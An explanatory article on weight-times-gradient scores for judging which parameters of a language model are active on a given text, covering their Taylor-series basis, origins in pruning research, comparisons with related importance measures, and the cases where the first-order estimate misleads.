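# Gradient-based scores of parameter activation in language models

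## What it means for a weight to be active

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using numbers called weights, or parameters, that are fixed after training. A model with seven billion weights applies the same seven billion to a line of Python as to a question about the Roman senate, but how much each weight matters to the result varies from text to text. Gradient-based scores of parameter activation estimate this by multiplying each weight by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight. Researchers then treat the weights with high scores on a given text as "active" for that text.

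*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the interpretability company Goodfire, assumes that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input, or at least not to the same degree. If it used them all equally on every input, it would have no separable parts with jobs of their own, and nobody could understand it by taking it apart.

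### Inside a transformer layer

Almost all large language models are transformers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as a stack of identically built blocks, or layers, usually between 12 and 96 of them and sometimes more. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then adds its result to the vector it receives, so a running total, usually called the residual stream, passes through the whole model at every token position. Layers near the input are called shallow, and those near the output are called deep.

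Each layer adds to the residual stream twice. The first addition comes from attention, the only part of the layer that moves information between token positions. Three weight matrices, Q, K and V, multiply the vector at each position to produce a query, a key and a value. The model compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into proportions that sum to one, and averages the values in those proportions. A fourth matrix, O, maps the average back to the width of the residual stream. Each layer runs several of these units, called attention heads, in parallel.

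The second addition comes from a feed-forward network, or MLP, which treats each position separately. *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up these networks, sets out the variant that Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral share, under the name SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = (xW_{\text{up}} \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}))\,W_{\text{down}}$$

The up and gate matrices each turn the incoming vector x into another vector, usually a longer one. The symbol ⊙ means that these two vectors are multiplied entry by entry, and the down matrix brings the product back to the original width. Each entry of the product is a neuron, and its value on a particular input is the neuron's activation. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the gate controls how strongly each neuron activates. Older networks use ReLU, a cruder function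 that returns exactly zero for every negative number.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the whole layer in two lines:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \mathrm{attention}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{FFN}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

For simplicity, they leave out the step where the model normalises the vector, which happens before attention and again before the feed-forward network. The textbook version subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. This keeps the numbers in a range that suits training. It also makes a change to one entry slightly alter all the others, which is one reason the effects of separate weights do not simply add up.

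After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The gradient of a number such as a logit or the loss is a list of its derivatives, one for each weight. Each derivative is the rate at which that number would change if the weight rose slightly. Software computes the entire list in a single backward pass through the model.

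### A fixed number with a changing effect

In *Exploring Activation Patterns of Parameters in Language Models* (AAAI 2025), Wang, Dai and colleagues ask which weights a network activates to determine its output, and whether these differ between kinds of text. A neuron's activation depends on the input, but a weight has the same value for every input, so "active" has to mean that the weight affects the output for a particular input. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the model's output with its output when the weight is set to zero. Setting a weight or a larger component to zero and measuring the change is called ablation, or masking. Ablating every weight of a seven-billion-weight model separately would take seven billion extra runs for each text, so an estimate that needs one backward pass is appealing.

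The effect can vary even in a neuron with only two incoming weights, such as 2 and −1, that applies ReLU to the weighted sum of its inputs.

| Incoming values | Sum | Output | Output without the 2 | Output without the −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Removing the weight of 2 lowers the output from 5 to 0 in the top row but doesn't change it in the other two rows.

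Bushnaq and colleagues name two ways in which weights can be inactive like this, and the lower two rows show a small example of each. In the middle row, the neuron is off. Its output is zero, so the weights leading out of it multiply zero and have no effect downstream. In the bottom row, the incoming values are orthogonal to the weights. When (1, 2) is multiplied with (2, −1), the two products cancel, so the pair of weights contributes nothing.

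The last column shows that both descriptions need care when applied to a single weight. In the middle row, the −1 keeps the neuron off, and removing it switches the neuron on. But a small change to that weight has no effect, so its gradient is zero and a gradient-based score will miss it. In the bottom row, the two weights are idle as a pair, since deleting both leaves the output at zero, but deleting only the −1 raises the output to 2. Orthogonality is a property of a group of weights taken together, which is part of why Bushnaq and colleagues argue for dividing a model into directions in the space of all its weights (parameter components) instead of single weights. A single weight is idle by itself when the number it multiplies is zero or close to zero.

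In a SwiGLU network, a neuron can also be off to varying degrees. SiLU maps an input of −5 to about −0.03, so the neuron still passes on a small signal and the weights around it are almost inactive. Any list of active weights in such a model therefore depends on a threshold.

### Pruning, and what it says about importance

The idea of scoring weights comes from pruning, which permanently removes the weights that some criterion ranks as unimportant, usually by setting them to zero. Many criteria depend on how the model behaves on real text, so they require first running the model on a sample called the calibration set. A common measure of the damage from pruning is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. A perplexity of 5 is roughly what a model would score if it gave five tokens equal probability at every step.

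Wang and colleagues pruned half the weights of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, using Wanda with general web text as the calibration set. Wanda ranks weights by their size and their input activations. Perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles rose from 5.12 to 6.46. This moderate loss suggests that importance is spread very unevenly over the weights. It is weaker evidence about activity as defined in the table above, because a pruned weight is removed for every text, including texts on which it would have mattered, and a remaining weight may do nothing on most texts.

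### Active neurons and active weights

A larger body of research counts neurons. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) defines activation sparsity as the tendency of a network's hidden values to include many zeros or near-zeros, in a pattern that depends on the input. In ReLU networks the zeros are exact and easy to count. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that on average 92.73% of the feed-forward activations are zero in Nemotron-H-8B, an eight-billion-weight model that squares the output of ReLU. In a 162-million-weight model with the same activation function, about half of the activations were zero at the start of training, as expected with random weights, and the share quickly rose to 82%.

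Models with SwiGLU have almost no exact zeros, so Szatkowski and colleagues measure how many entries can be set to zero with little loss of accuracy. In each vector they keep the entries with the largest absolute values, just enough to make up a chosen fraction of the vector's total absolute value, and set the rest to zero. They define a model's critical sparsity as the highest share of zeros at which it keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. Critical sparsity tended to grow with model size across the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. It also varied a good deal between tasks. In LLaDA-8B, a model that refines a whole passage in parallel instead of writing it word by word, the critical sparsity of the neurons was about 83% on a test of physical common sense but only 51% on a test of resolving pronouns.

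If the useful neurons change with the input, choosing them anew for each input should work better than any fixed choice. *ExpertWeaver* (2026) offers some evidence that it does. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, keeping the half of the neurons with the strongest gate values on each input gave better results than pruning half of the weights with Wanda or with SparseGPT, another standard method. The comparison favors the flexible approach, which keeps every weight available for the next input. That advantage matters because many of the weights that a fixed method removes are useful for some inputs.

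Counting active neurons also gives some information about weights. As *ActTail* (2026) explains, a channel with a zero activation takes no part in the computation, so the hardware can skip the weights attached to it. A score for each weight could add to this by covering more of the model. Szatkowski and colleagues studied only feed-forward layers, whereas Wang and colleagues count the weights in all seven matrices of a layer (Q, K, V and O in attention, and three in the MLP). By the dimensions that Jurafsky and Martin give, the original transformer had vectors of 512 entries and 2,048 neurons per layer. Its four attention matrices then hold about 1.05 million weights, against 2.1 million in the two feed-forward matrices of that older design, so a count of neurons leaves out a third of the weights in such a layer. A score for each weight could also give finer detail, because hundreds or thousands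 of weights lead into a single neuron, and they need not all have contributed to it when it is on.

A gradient-based score also takes into account what happens downstream. Later layers may hardly respond to a large activation or a large weight, and size alone does not reveal this. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, argue that ranking by magnitude may give high importance to weights that do nothing, while ranking by gradient alone may favour weights to which the output is sensitive but that are too small to matter. Multiplying the two is meant to guard against both mistakes.

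Several of these quantities have similar names. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026), a comparison of methods for finding and steering features in language models, treats activation values, gradients with respect to activations and gradients with respect to weights as separate signals. The scores discussed here use gradients with respect to weights. Zhang and colleagues likewise classify ablation as causal attribution and put gradient methods in a separate category, which is sensible because ablation measures an effect that a gradient only predicts.

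"Active parameters" has another meaning in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token, which passes through 8 of the 128 experts in each layer. Those 3 billion weights are active in the sense that the computation includes them, which doesn't mean that each one affects the output.

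### What the scores are for

Researchers have used weight-level scores to study how many weights matter on a given text and in which layers they lie, whether different texts depend on different weights, and whether a few weights matter far more than all the rest. Wang and colleagues came to the second question from earlier work on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. In that work, improving one ability of a general model tended to weaken its others, as though the abilities were competing for room. On the third question, Datta and colleagues report that LLaMA3.2-3B's performance fell to near zero on most of their tests after they masked about 1,500 of its roughly three billion weights, chosen by score.

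The evidence needed for a claim about active weights depends on how many weights it covers. Anyone can check a claim about 1,500 weights by removing them and running the model again. Counting the active weights in a layer, or comparing the weights that two texts depend on, involves tens of millions of weights, most of them with tiny effects that nobody has measured individually. The accuracy of those results therefore depends on how well the effects are estimated.

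## Multiplying a weight by its gradient

Let f(w) be the model's output as a function of a single weight w, with the input and all other weights held fixed. The effect of ablating that weight is f(w) − f(0). An ordinary forward pass gives f(w) and the backward pass gives the derivative f′(w), so only f(0) is unknown.

A Taylor series estimates the missing value. It predicts a function at one point from its value and derivatives at another. Here the starting point is the trained value, and a step of −w leads to zero:

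$$f(0) = f(w) - w\,f'(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2 f''(w) - \dots$$

Moving the terms around gives

$$f(w) - f(0) = w\,f'(w) - \tfrac{1}{2}w^2 f''(w) + \dots$$

The weight-times-gradient score is the first term on the right, and the terms after it make up the error. On a graph of f, computing the score amounts to following the tangent at w to zero. The score is exact if f is a straight line between w and zero.

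Wang and colleagues define the activation of a weight $w_i$ on a text s in this way:

$$A(s, w_i) = \lvert D(s, w_i) - D(s, 0)\rvert \approx \left\lvert w_i\,\frac{\partial D(s, w_i)}{\partial w_i}\right\rvert$$

D is the logit of the most probable next token. The score is in logit units, so a score of 0.001 is a prediction that zeroing the weight would raise or lower that logit by 0.001. Wang and colleagues took the approach from SparseGPT and LLM-Pruner, two pruning methods that go beyond first derivatives, and kept only the first-order part. They call the result "a very rough calculation" in their list of limitations and explain that their machines could not handle a more refined one.

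A transformer uses the same weight at every token position, so the derivative is a sum over positions. For a weight $w_{ij}$ that carries input j to unit i,

$$w_{ij}\frac{\partial D}{\partial w_{ij}} = w_{ij}\sum_t x_j(t)\,\delta_i(t)$$

where $x_j(t)$ is the incoming value at position t and $\delta_i(t)$ is the rate at which the logit changes with the weighted sum in unit i at that position. The score is large only if the weight, the incoming value and the downstream sensitivity are large together at some position. It is also a net figure, because a weight can raise the logit through one word of the text and lower it through another.

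### Two weights in a chain

A network with two weights shows what the score gets right and how people can misread it. Let

$$f = w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x), \qquad x = 1,\; w_1 = 2,\; w_2 = 3$$

The output is 6. The derivative with respect to $w_1$ is $w_2 x = 3$, so the score of $w_1$ is 2 × 3 = 6. The derivative with respect to $w_2$ is ReLU(2) = 2, so its score is 3 × 2 = 6. Setting either weight to zero reduces the output from 6 to 0, so each score equals the true effect of ablating that weight.

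The two scores sum to 12, but the output is only 6, and deleting both weights lowers it by 6. The whole output depends on each weight, so deleting either one removes all of it. Each score therefore estimates the effect of deleting that weight alone, rather than its share of the output.

In a plain stack of ReLU layers without biases or residual connections, doubling all the weights of one layer doubles the output. By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, the signed scores within each layer therefore sum to the output, so the scores of a 30-layer network sum to 30 times its output. A layer with more active weights than another has the same total, either spread over more weights or with more cancellation between positive and negative scores. Residual connections and normalisation break the exact rule in a transformer, but the scores still aren't shares of the output.

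### Origins in pruning

The formula is almost as old as the modern training of neural networks. In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this directly took a full pass through the training data for each unit. To avoid that, they imagined a gate α that multiplies the unit's outgoing signal, so that α = 1 leaves the network as it is and α = 0 removes the unit. They then estimated the relevance from the slope at α = 1:

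$$\hat\rho_i = -\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}\right|_{\alpha_i = 1}$$

Near the end of the paper, they remark that the procedure would work equally well with a gate on each connection. A gated connection has the weight αw, so the chain rule gives ∂E/∂α = w·∂E/∂w at α = 1. Their relevance measure, applied to connections, is therefore the negative of the error's weight-times-gradient score.

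They also had evidence against judging by the size of weights. They trained a network with four inputs on a task that it could solve perfectly from input A alone, although inputs B and C were partly correlated with the right answer. The averages over 100 training runs were as follows.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the output | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Weight from the input | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
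| Estimated relevance | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The weights follow the correlations, so judging by them, B and C matter somewhat. The relevance estimates identify only A as important, which matches the results of actual removal. However, the estimate for A differs from the 5.36 increase in error measured when A was removed, so the estimates are useful only for ranking.

A year later, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wrote out the Taylor series for deleting weights $u_i$ from a network that reads handwritten digits:

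$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j + \dots$$

The g's are first derivatives of the error, and the h's are second derivatives, which form a matrix called the Hessian. For their 2,600 weights, the Hessian had about 6.5 million entries, so they kept only its diagonal. They also dropped the first sum, reasoning that a fully trained network is at a local minimum of the error, where every first derivative is zero. This left a saliency of $h_{ii}u_i^2/2$ for each weight.

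So they discarded the term that Wang and colleagues keep. Their reason is weaker for a language model reading a particular text. Training pushes the average gradient over all the training data towards zero, but the gradient on a single text can still be large, because gradients on different texts can have opposite signs and cancel in the average. Training also minimises the loss, not a logit, so nothing forces a logit's gradient to zero.

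Later pruning methods went back to the first-order term. Molchanov and colleagues (2017) used it on image networks, multiplying a feature map's activations by their gradients to estimate how much removing the map would change the loss. SNIP, by Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2019), put a gate on every connection, as Mozer and Smolensky had suggested, and ranked connections by the absolute derivative before training. LLM-Pruner, by Ma, Fang and Wang (2023), applied the expansion to large language models to remove whole groups of interdependent weights, and included an approximate second-order term.

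Datta and colleagues acknowledge this earlier work but argue that earlier researchers used the product of weight and gradient only as a step in pruning and did not study it for its own sake. This is broadly right, with some exceptions. Mozer and Smolensky listed understanding a network's behaviour among their aims. Le Cun and colleagues plotted the saliencies of a 10,000-weight digit network, were surprised to find that large groups of weights were expendable, and removed its second-to-last layer. Datta and colleagues are new in using the first-order product systematically to describe a large language model, studying how the product varies across layers and texts without aiming to prune anything.

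### Logit or loss

Wang and colleagues differentiate a logit, whereas Datta and colleagues differentiate the loss. If $z_k$ is the logit of token k and $p_k$ its probability, the two derivatives have a simple relation:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial w}$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. If the vocabulary has two tokens and the model gives the correct one probability p, the right-hand side is −(1 − p) times the difference between the derivatives of the two logits. The factor 1 − p is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. Loss-based scores therefore shrink as the model becomes more confident in a correct prediction, even though the same weights still produce that prediction.

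Mozer and Smolensky found an early form of this problem. They trained a small network to switch its output on when inputs A and B were both on (the rule), or when all four inputs were off (the exception). One hidden unit learned the rule and another learned the exception. By their account, the rule unit handled fifteen of the sixteen input patterns and was obviously more relevant, yet its relevance measured with the usual squared error was 0.029, against 0.033 for the exception unit. The network had learned the exception last, when its errors on the other fifteen patterns were already tiny, and the slope of a squared error shrinks along with the error. When they used the absolute error, whose slope doesn't shrink, the relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

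The loss of a language model also flattens out near a perfect prediction, so an average of loss-based scores over many tokens mostly reflects the tokens that the model predicts badly. This may suit someone looking for weights that could improve the model, but it distorts the results for someone who wants to know which weights the model uses on easy text.

A logit-based score can be large for a weight that has no effect on the model's predictions. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them changes no probability. Suppose removing one weight would lower every logit by 4, and removing another would lower only the top logit by 1. Their logit-based scores are 4 and 1, but removing the first weight would not change the model's predictions, and its loss-based score is 0. If the top token is correct, the second weight's loss-based score is 1 −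 p in absolute value, where p is the probability the model gives that token.

The choice of token also affects what the score measures. Wang and colleagues use the model's top prediction, so their score needs no correct answer and describes what drives that prediction even when it is wrong. Datta and colleagues use the text that actually followed, so their score measures support for the right answer.

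### Averages and signs

Both groups usually want a score for a collection of texts. Zhang and colleagues average either the signed scores or their absolute values, and the two averages can rank weights in opposite orders. If one weight scores +3 on the first text and −3 on the second, and another scores +1 on both, the signed averages are 0 and 1 and the absolute averages are 3 and 1. The first weight matters a great deal on each text, but its signed scores cancel because they have opposite signs.

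Wang and colleagues averaged absolute scores over 64 samples from each dataset. This is the safer choice for measuring activity, but it takes more compute because each text needs its own gradient. Backpropagating the summed loss of a batch combines positive and negative contributions before anyone can take an absolute value. On text like the training data, a well-trained model's average loss gradient is also close to zero, a fact Le Cun and colleagues relied on, so averaging before taking the absolute value would make even the model's most important weights look inactive.

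Dropping the sign also loses some information. In the logit version, a positive score means that the weight raises the top token's logit, and a negative score means that it lowers it. Without the sign, a weight can get the same score on two texts where it has opposite effects.

### Weight-adjusted gradients

Datta and colleagues keep the sign and reverse it. For a loss ℓ on a sample z, their weight-adjusted gradient, or WAG, of a weight $\theta_i$ is

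$$\mathrm{WAG}_i = -\theta_i\,\frac{\partial \ell(z;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Datta and colleagues explain the minus sign as matching the direction in which the loss descends. The Taylor series gives it a more concrete meaning. Setting $\theta_i$ to zero changes the loss by approximately $-\theta_i\,\partial\ell/\partial\theta_i$, so WAG is a first-order estimate of how much the loss rises when the weight is removed. A positive value indicates that the weight helps the prediction, and a negative value indicates that it hurts. They rank weights from the lowest WAG, from the highest, and by absolute value. In their masking experiments, removing the weights with the lowest WAG does about as much harm as removing those with the highest, which the first-order estimate would not predict.

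They prove three theorems about WAG. The first concerns a change of coordinates. For a non-zero weight, let $u_i = \log\lvert\theta_i\rvert$. Then

$$\mathrm{WAG}_i = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_i}$$

The proof starts from $\theta_i = \mathrm{sign}(\theta_i)\,e^{u_i}$. Differentiating gives $\partial\theta_i/\partial u_i = \theta_i$, so by the chain rule $\partial\ell/\partial u_i = \theta_i\,\partial\ell/\partial\theta_i$. A given step in $u_i$ changes the weight by the same percentage whether the weight is 5 or 0.005.

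The second theorem spells out what follows for proportional changes. If every weight moves from $\theta_i$ to $\theta_i(1+\epsilon_i)$, with all the $\epsilon_i$ small, then

$$\ell(z;\theta') - \ell(z;\theta) = -\sum_i \epsilon_i\,\mathrm{WAG}_i + O(\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2)$$

To first order, changing the weights from $\theta_i$ to $\theta_i'$ changes the loss by $\sum_i (\theta_i' - \theta_i)\,\partial\ell/\partial\theta_i$. When each weight moves by $\epsilon_i\theta_i$, this sum becomes $\sum_i \epsilon_i\theta_i\,\partial\ell/\partial\theta_i$. Increasing a weight with a WAG of 0.5 by one percent should therefore lower the loss by about 0.005.

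The third theorem identifies the most damaging combination of small proportional changes. Collect all the WAG values in a vector v, and allow any ε of length r. The largest first-order rise in the loss is $r\lVert v\rVert$, and the perturbation that produces it is

$$\epsilon^\star = -\,r\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The rise in loss is −ε·v, by the second theorem. The dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the rise cannot exceed $r\lVert v\rVert$, and it reaches that value only when ε points opposite to v. For two weights with WAG values of 3 and −4, and r = 0.01, the worst perturbation shrinks the first weight by 0.6% and enlarges the second by 0.8%, which raises the loss by about 0.05.

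Datta and colleagues conclude that trained language models are "scale-balanced" systems, in which many weights have to keep the right relative sizes, and that WAG identifies the directions in which this balance is most fragile. The theorems alone don't establish this, because they hold for any smooth loss, whether the network is trained or has random weights. They also describe small percentage changes, whereas removing a weight is a change of −100%, which is infinitely far away in the logarithmic coordinates of the first theorem. Finally, the worst direction generally involves all the weights. A small group can dominate it only if the WAG values are very unequal, which has to be measured.

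### Scores that look similar

Researchers also rank weights or neurons by several other quantities. These measure somewhat different things, so a result about one of them may not hold for weight-times-gradient scores.

| Score | Formula | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | $\lvert w\rvert$ | The size of the weight, whatever the text |
| Gradient alone | $\lvert \partial \ell/\partial w\rvert$ | The effect of a small change of fixed size |
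| Wanda | $\lvert w_{ij}\rvert \cdot \lVert X_j\rVert_2$ | The strength of the signal that the weight passes to the next unit |
| Fisher information (diagonal) | $\mathbb{E}\left[(\partial \ell/\partial w)^2\right]$ | The typical sensitivity of the loss, in either direction |
| Optimal Brain Damage | $\tfrac{1}{2}h_{ii}w_i^2$ | The cost of removal from a trained minimum |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | $w_i^2 \,/\, 2[H^{-1}]_{ii}$ | The cost of removal after the other weights adjust |
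| Integrated gradients | $s\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha s)}{\partial s}\,d\alpha$ | The effect of turning a neuron's activation s down to zero |

Ranking weights by magnitude, by gradient and by the product of the two can give three different results. Suppose a unit adds up its weighted inputs, with weights of 5, 1 and 0.01 and inputs of 0.1, 2 and 10. Ranking by magnitude puts the weight of 5 first. The gradient of the sum with respect to each weight is the input to that weight, so ranking by gradient puts the weight of 0.01 first. The products are 0.5, 2 and 0.1, so ranking by product puts the weight of 1 first. Because the unit is linear, each product is exactly the amount by which the output would fall if that weight were set to zero.

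A deeper reason to prefer the product is that it stays the same when weights are rescaled without changing the network's output. In the two-weight chain above, multiplying $w_1$ by 10 and dividing $w_2$ by 10 leaves the output at 20 × 0.3 = 6. But $w_1$ is now the larger weight and $w_2$ has the larger gradient, the reverse of before. The product of weight and gradient is still 6 for both. The same rescaling is possible in the SwiGLU networks of current language models, where one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights in the up matrix by a constant and divide its outgoing weights in the down matrix by the same constant. Magnitude or gradient alone can therefore rank weights by differences in scale that don't affect what the model computes.

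The gradient alone is a sensible criterion for choosing which weights to train further, because a weight of 0.01 may be worth changing even though deleting it would hardly matter. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Performance with Gradient-Based Parameter Selection*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune language models by updating only the weights whose gradients on the target task have large absolute values.

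**Wanda.** In Sun and colleagues' formula for Wanda, $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the summed squares of input j over all tokens in the calibration set. The method needs no gradients, so it takes little compute, but it leaves out the factor $\delta_i(t)$, the sensitivity of everything downstream. Consider two hidden neurons that each receive an input of 1. The first has an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 0.1, and the second has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3. Wanda scores the incoming weights 4 and 1, although their effects on the output are 0.4 and 3.

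Wanda only compares weights leading into the same unit. For a single token, those weights share the same downstream factor, so Wanda and the absolute score rank them identically. Over several tokens, the rankings can differ. Suppose two weights of 1 lead into one unit, and the logit's sensitivity to that unit is 0 at one position and 2 at another. The first weight receives an input of 3 at the first position and 0 at the second, while the second weight receives 0 and then 1. Wanda gives scores of 3 and 1, and the weight-times-gradient scores are 0 and 2.

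Fisher information, a measure from statistics, uses squared gradients. For a language model, its diagonal entries are the mean squared derivatives of a token's log-probability with respect to each weight, and researchers usually compute them with the tokens that occur in a text. Continual-learning methods such as Elastic Weight Consolidation use these values to decide which weights to hold in place while a model learns a new task. Squaring prevents positive and negative gradients from cancelling, but the Fisher value doesn't take the size of the weight into account. A weight of 0.1 with gradients of +3 and −3 on two texts has a Fisher value of 9, and a weight of 2 with a gradient of 1 on both has a value of 1. The average absolute value of weight times gradient is 0.3 for the first weight and 2 for the second, so the two measures rank the weights in opposite orders.

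Fisher information also connects the first-order score with the second-order ones. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, show that in a network that fits its data well, the Hessian is approximately an average of products of gradients, and they note that with a cross-entropy error, the kind that language models use, the Fisher information matrix takes its place. If so, the saliency from *Optimal Brain Damage* becomes

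$$\tfrac{1}{2}h_{ii}w_i^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(w_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right]$$

which is half the mean square of the weight-times-gradient score. The practical difference from an average of absolute scores is then a greater emphasis on rare, large values. A weight that scores 3 on each of two texts has a mean absolute score of 3 and a mean square of 9. One that scores 0 and 5 has a lower mean, 2.5, and a higher mean square, 12.5.

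**Second-order scores.** The first-order score of the loss gives no ranking at all when every gradient is zero. Suppose that the error depends on two weights a and b as

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-4)^2 + 5(b-2)^2$$

and that training has reached the minimum at a = 4 and b = 2. Both first-order scores are 0. Magnitude says that a is more important. The second derivatives are 1 and 10, so the saliencies from *Optimal Brain Damage* are 8 and 20. Deleting a really does cost 8 and deleting b really costs 20.

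Hassibi and Stork's method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the whole Hessian and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion. This can reverse the order again. Suppose two weights of 1 do nearly the same job, with second derivatives of 10 each and a cross term of 9, and a third weight of 1 has a second derivative of 4 and no cross terms with them. *Optimal Brain Damage* gives saliencies of 5, 5 and 2, and would delete the third weight. But if one of the first two is deleted and the other grows from 1 to 1.9, the error rises by only 0.95, so Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes one of those two.

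Hassibi and Stork found differences like this in a network with nine weights that had learned the exclusive-or function with zero error. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each deleted a different weight. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still compute the function, even after the other two were retrained. They also report that the Hessian was far from diagonal in every problem they examined, so the diagonal approximation that Optimal Brain Damage uses to reduce computation was a poor one for those problems.

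The full second-order score is arguably better for pruning, but it is less suited to identifying which weights a model is using on a given text. Both twins in the example are active, and removing either one while keeping all other weights fixed would raise the loss substantially. A low score from Optimal Brain Surgeon shows that a weight is replaceable, but the weight can still be active. The full score is also impractical for large models, because a Hessian for seven billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Methods for these models have to approximate the Hessian or use small blocks of it.

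Dai and colleagues (2022) made integrated gradients well known among language-model researchers by using it to look for "knowledge neurons", the feed-forward neurons that a model depends on to recall a particular fact. The method scores a neuron's activation instead of a weight. It scales the activation from zero up to its actual value, computes the gradient of the answer's probability at points along the way, and multiplies the average gradient by the activation.

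Averaging the gradient along the path deals with saturation. Suppose the output is 5·min(a, 1) + 0.5·b, where the activations a and b are 3 and 2. The first term has levelled off, so the gradient with respect to a is zero, and activation times gradient gives 0 for a and 1 for b. Integrated gradients gives 1 for b but 5 for a, which is how much the output would fall if a dropped to zero.

Even without saturation, a neuron's score can't replace the scores of its weights. A neuron's activation times its gradient equals the sum of the signed scores of its outgoing weights at that position. If two of these weights score +5 and −5 and the rest score 0, the neuron scores 0, although removing either weight would change the output considerably.

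Integrated gradients can also be applied to weights. Along a path that scales a single weight from zero to its trained value, the integral equals f(w) − f(0) exactly. The ordinary weight-times-gradient score uses only the gradient at the end of this path. The obstacle is computation, because each weight needs its own path. Scaling all the weights together requires only one path but changes what the scores mean. In the two-weight chain, the joint path gives each weight a score of 3. The scores now sum to the output of 6, but neither equals the effect of removing its weight.

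## How well the score predicts the effect of removing a weight

The weight-times-gradient score estimates the effect of removing a weight by following the tangent from the weight's trained value to zero, so it can be inaccurate when the output curves in between. For example, let f = sigmoid(wx), with w = 5 and x = 1, where the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output is 0.993 and its slope with respect to w is 0.0066, so the score is about 0.033. Setting w to zero lowers the output to 0.5, a drop of 0.493. The score is about 15 times too low because the function is saturated at w = 5, meaning that small changes to w barely change the output.

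Curvature can also make the score too high. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 5 through one weight and −4 through all the others combined. Its output and slope are both 1, so the weight's score is 5. Removing the weight lowers the sum to −4 and the output to 0, a drop of only 1. The score overestimates the drop because the tangent keeps falling after the output reaches zero.

Scores can also mislead when weights are redundant, because the effect of removing several weights together may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Let f = min(1, w₁ + w₂), with both weights equal to 1. The sum is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a small change to either weight has no effect and both scores are 0. Each score correctly predicts the effect of removing its own weight, because the other weight still brings the sum up to 1. But removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Ablating the weights one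 at a time would not reveal this either, since each removal has an effect of 0.

### Where transformers curve

The softmax in attention saturates much like the sigmoid. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that if only one key changes, the share of attention it receives is exactly a sigmoid of the product of query and key. When a head gives 99% of its attention to one token, small changes to its Q and K weights barely alter that share, so a gradient can miss the effect of a large change. They recompute the softmax exactly for each changed query or key, and use the gradient only for the rest of the network.

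The same thing happens at the low end. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a study of interventions on models' internal states, a small share of attention α becomes large only after the raw attention score changes by about log(1/α), which is 6.9 for a share of 0.001. The study also suggests a limit to how much this matters. Swapping a whole internal state for one from another input still had 90% of its effect when the attention shares were frozen.

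Normalisation also makes the output nonlinear. Suppose the model divides a vector with entries 10 and 1 by its length. The first entry becomes 10/√101, or about 0.995, and its derivative with respect to the original entry is about 0.001. The first-order estimate for removing the entry is therefore about 0.01, whereas the true effect is about 0.995. The estimate is too low because the derivative reflects only small changes, and making a dominant entry somewhat smaller hardly changes the vector's direction.

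In practice, normalisation may not be the main source of error. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared gradient estimates with the effects of real interventions in GPT-2 Small, a version fine-tuned to work without normalisation, and a version with ordinary fine-tuning. The estimates were about equally accurate in all three.

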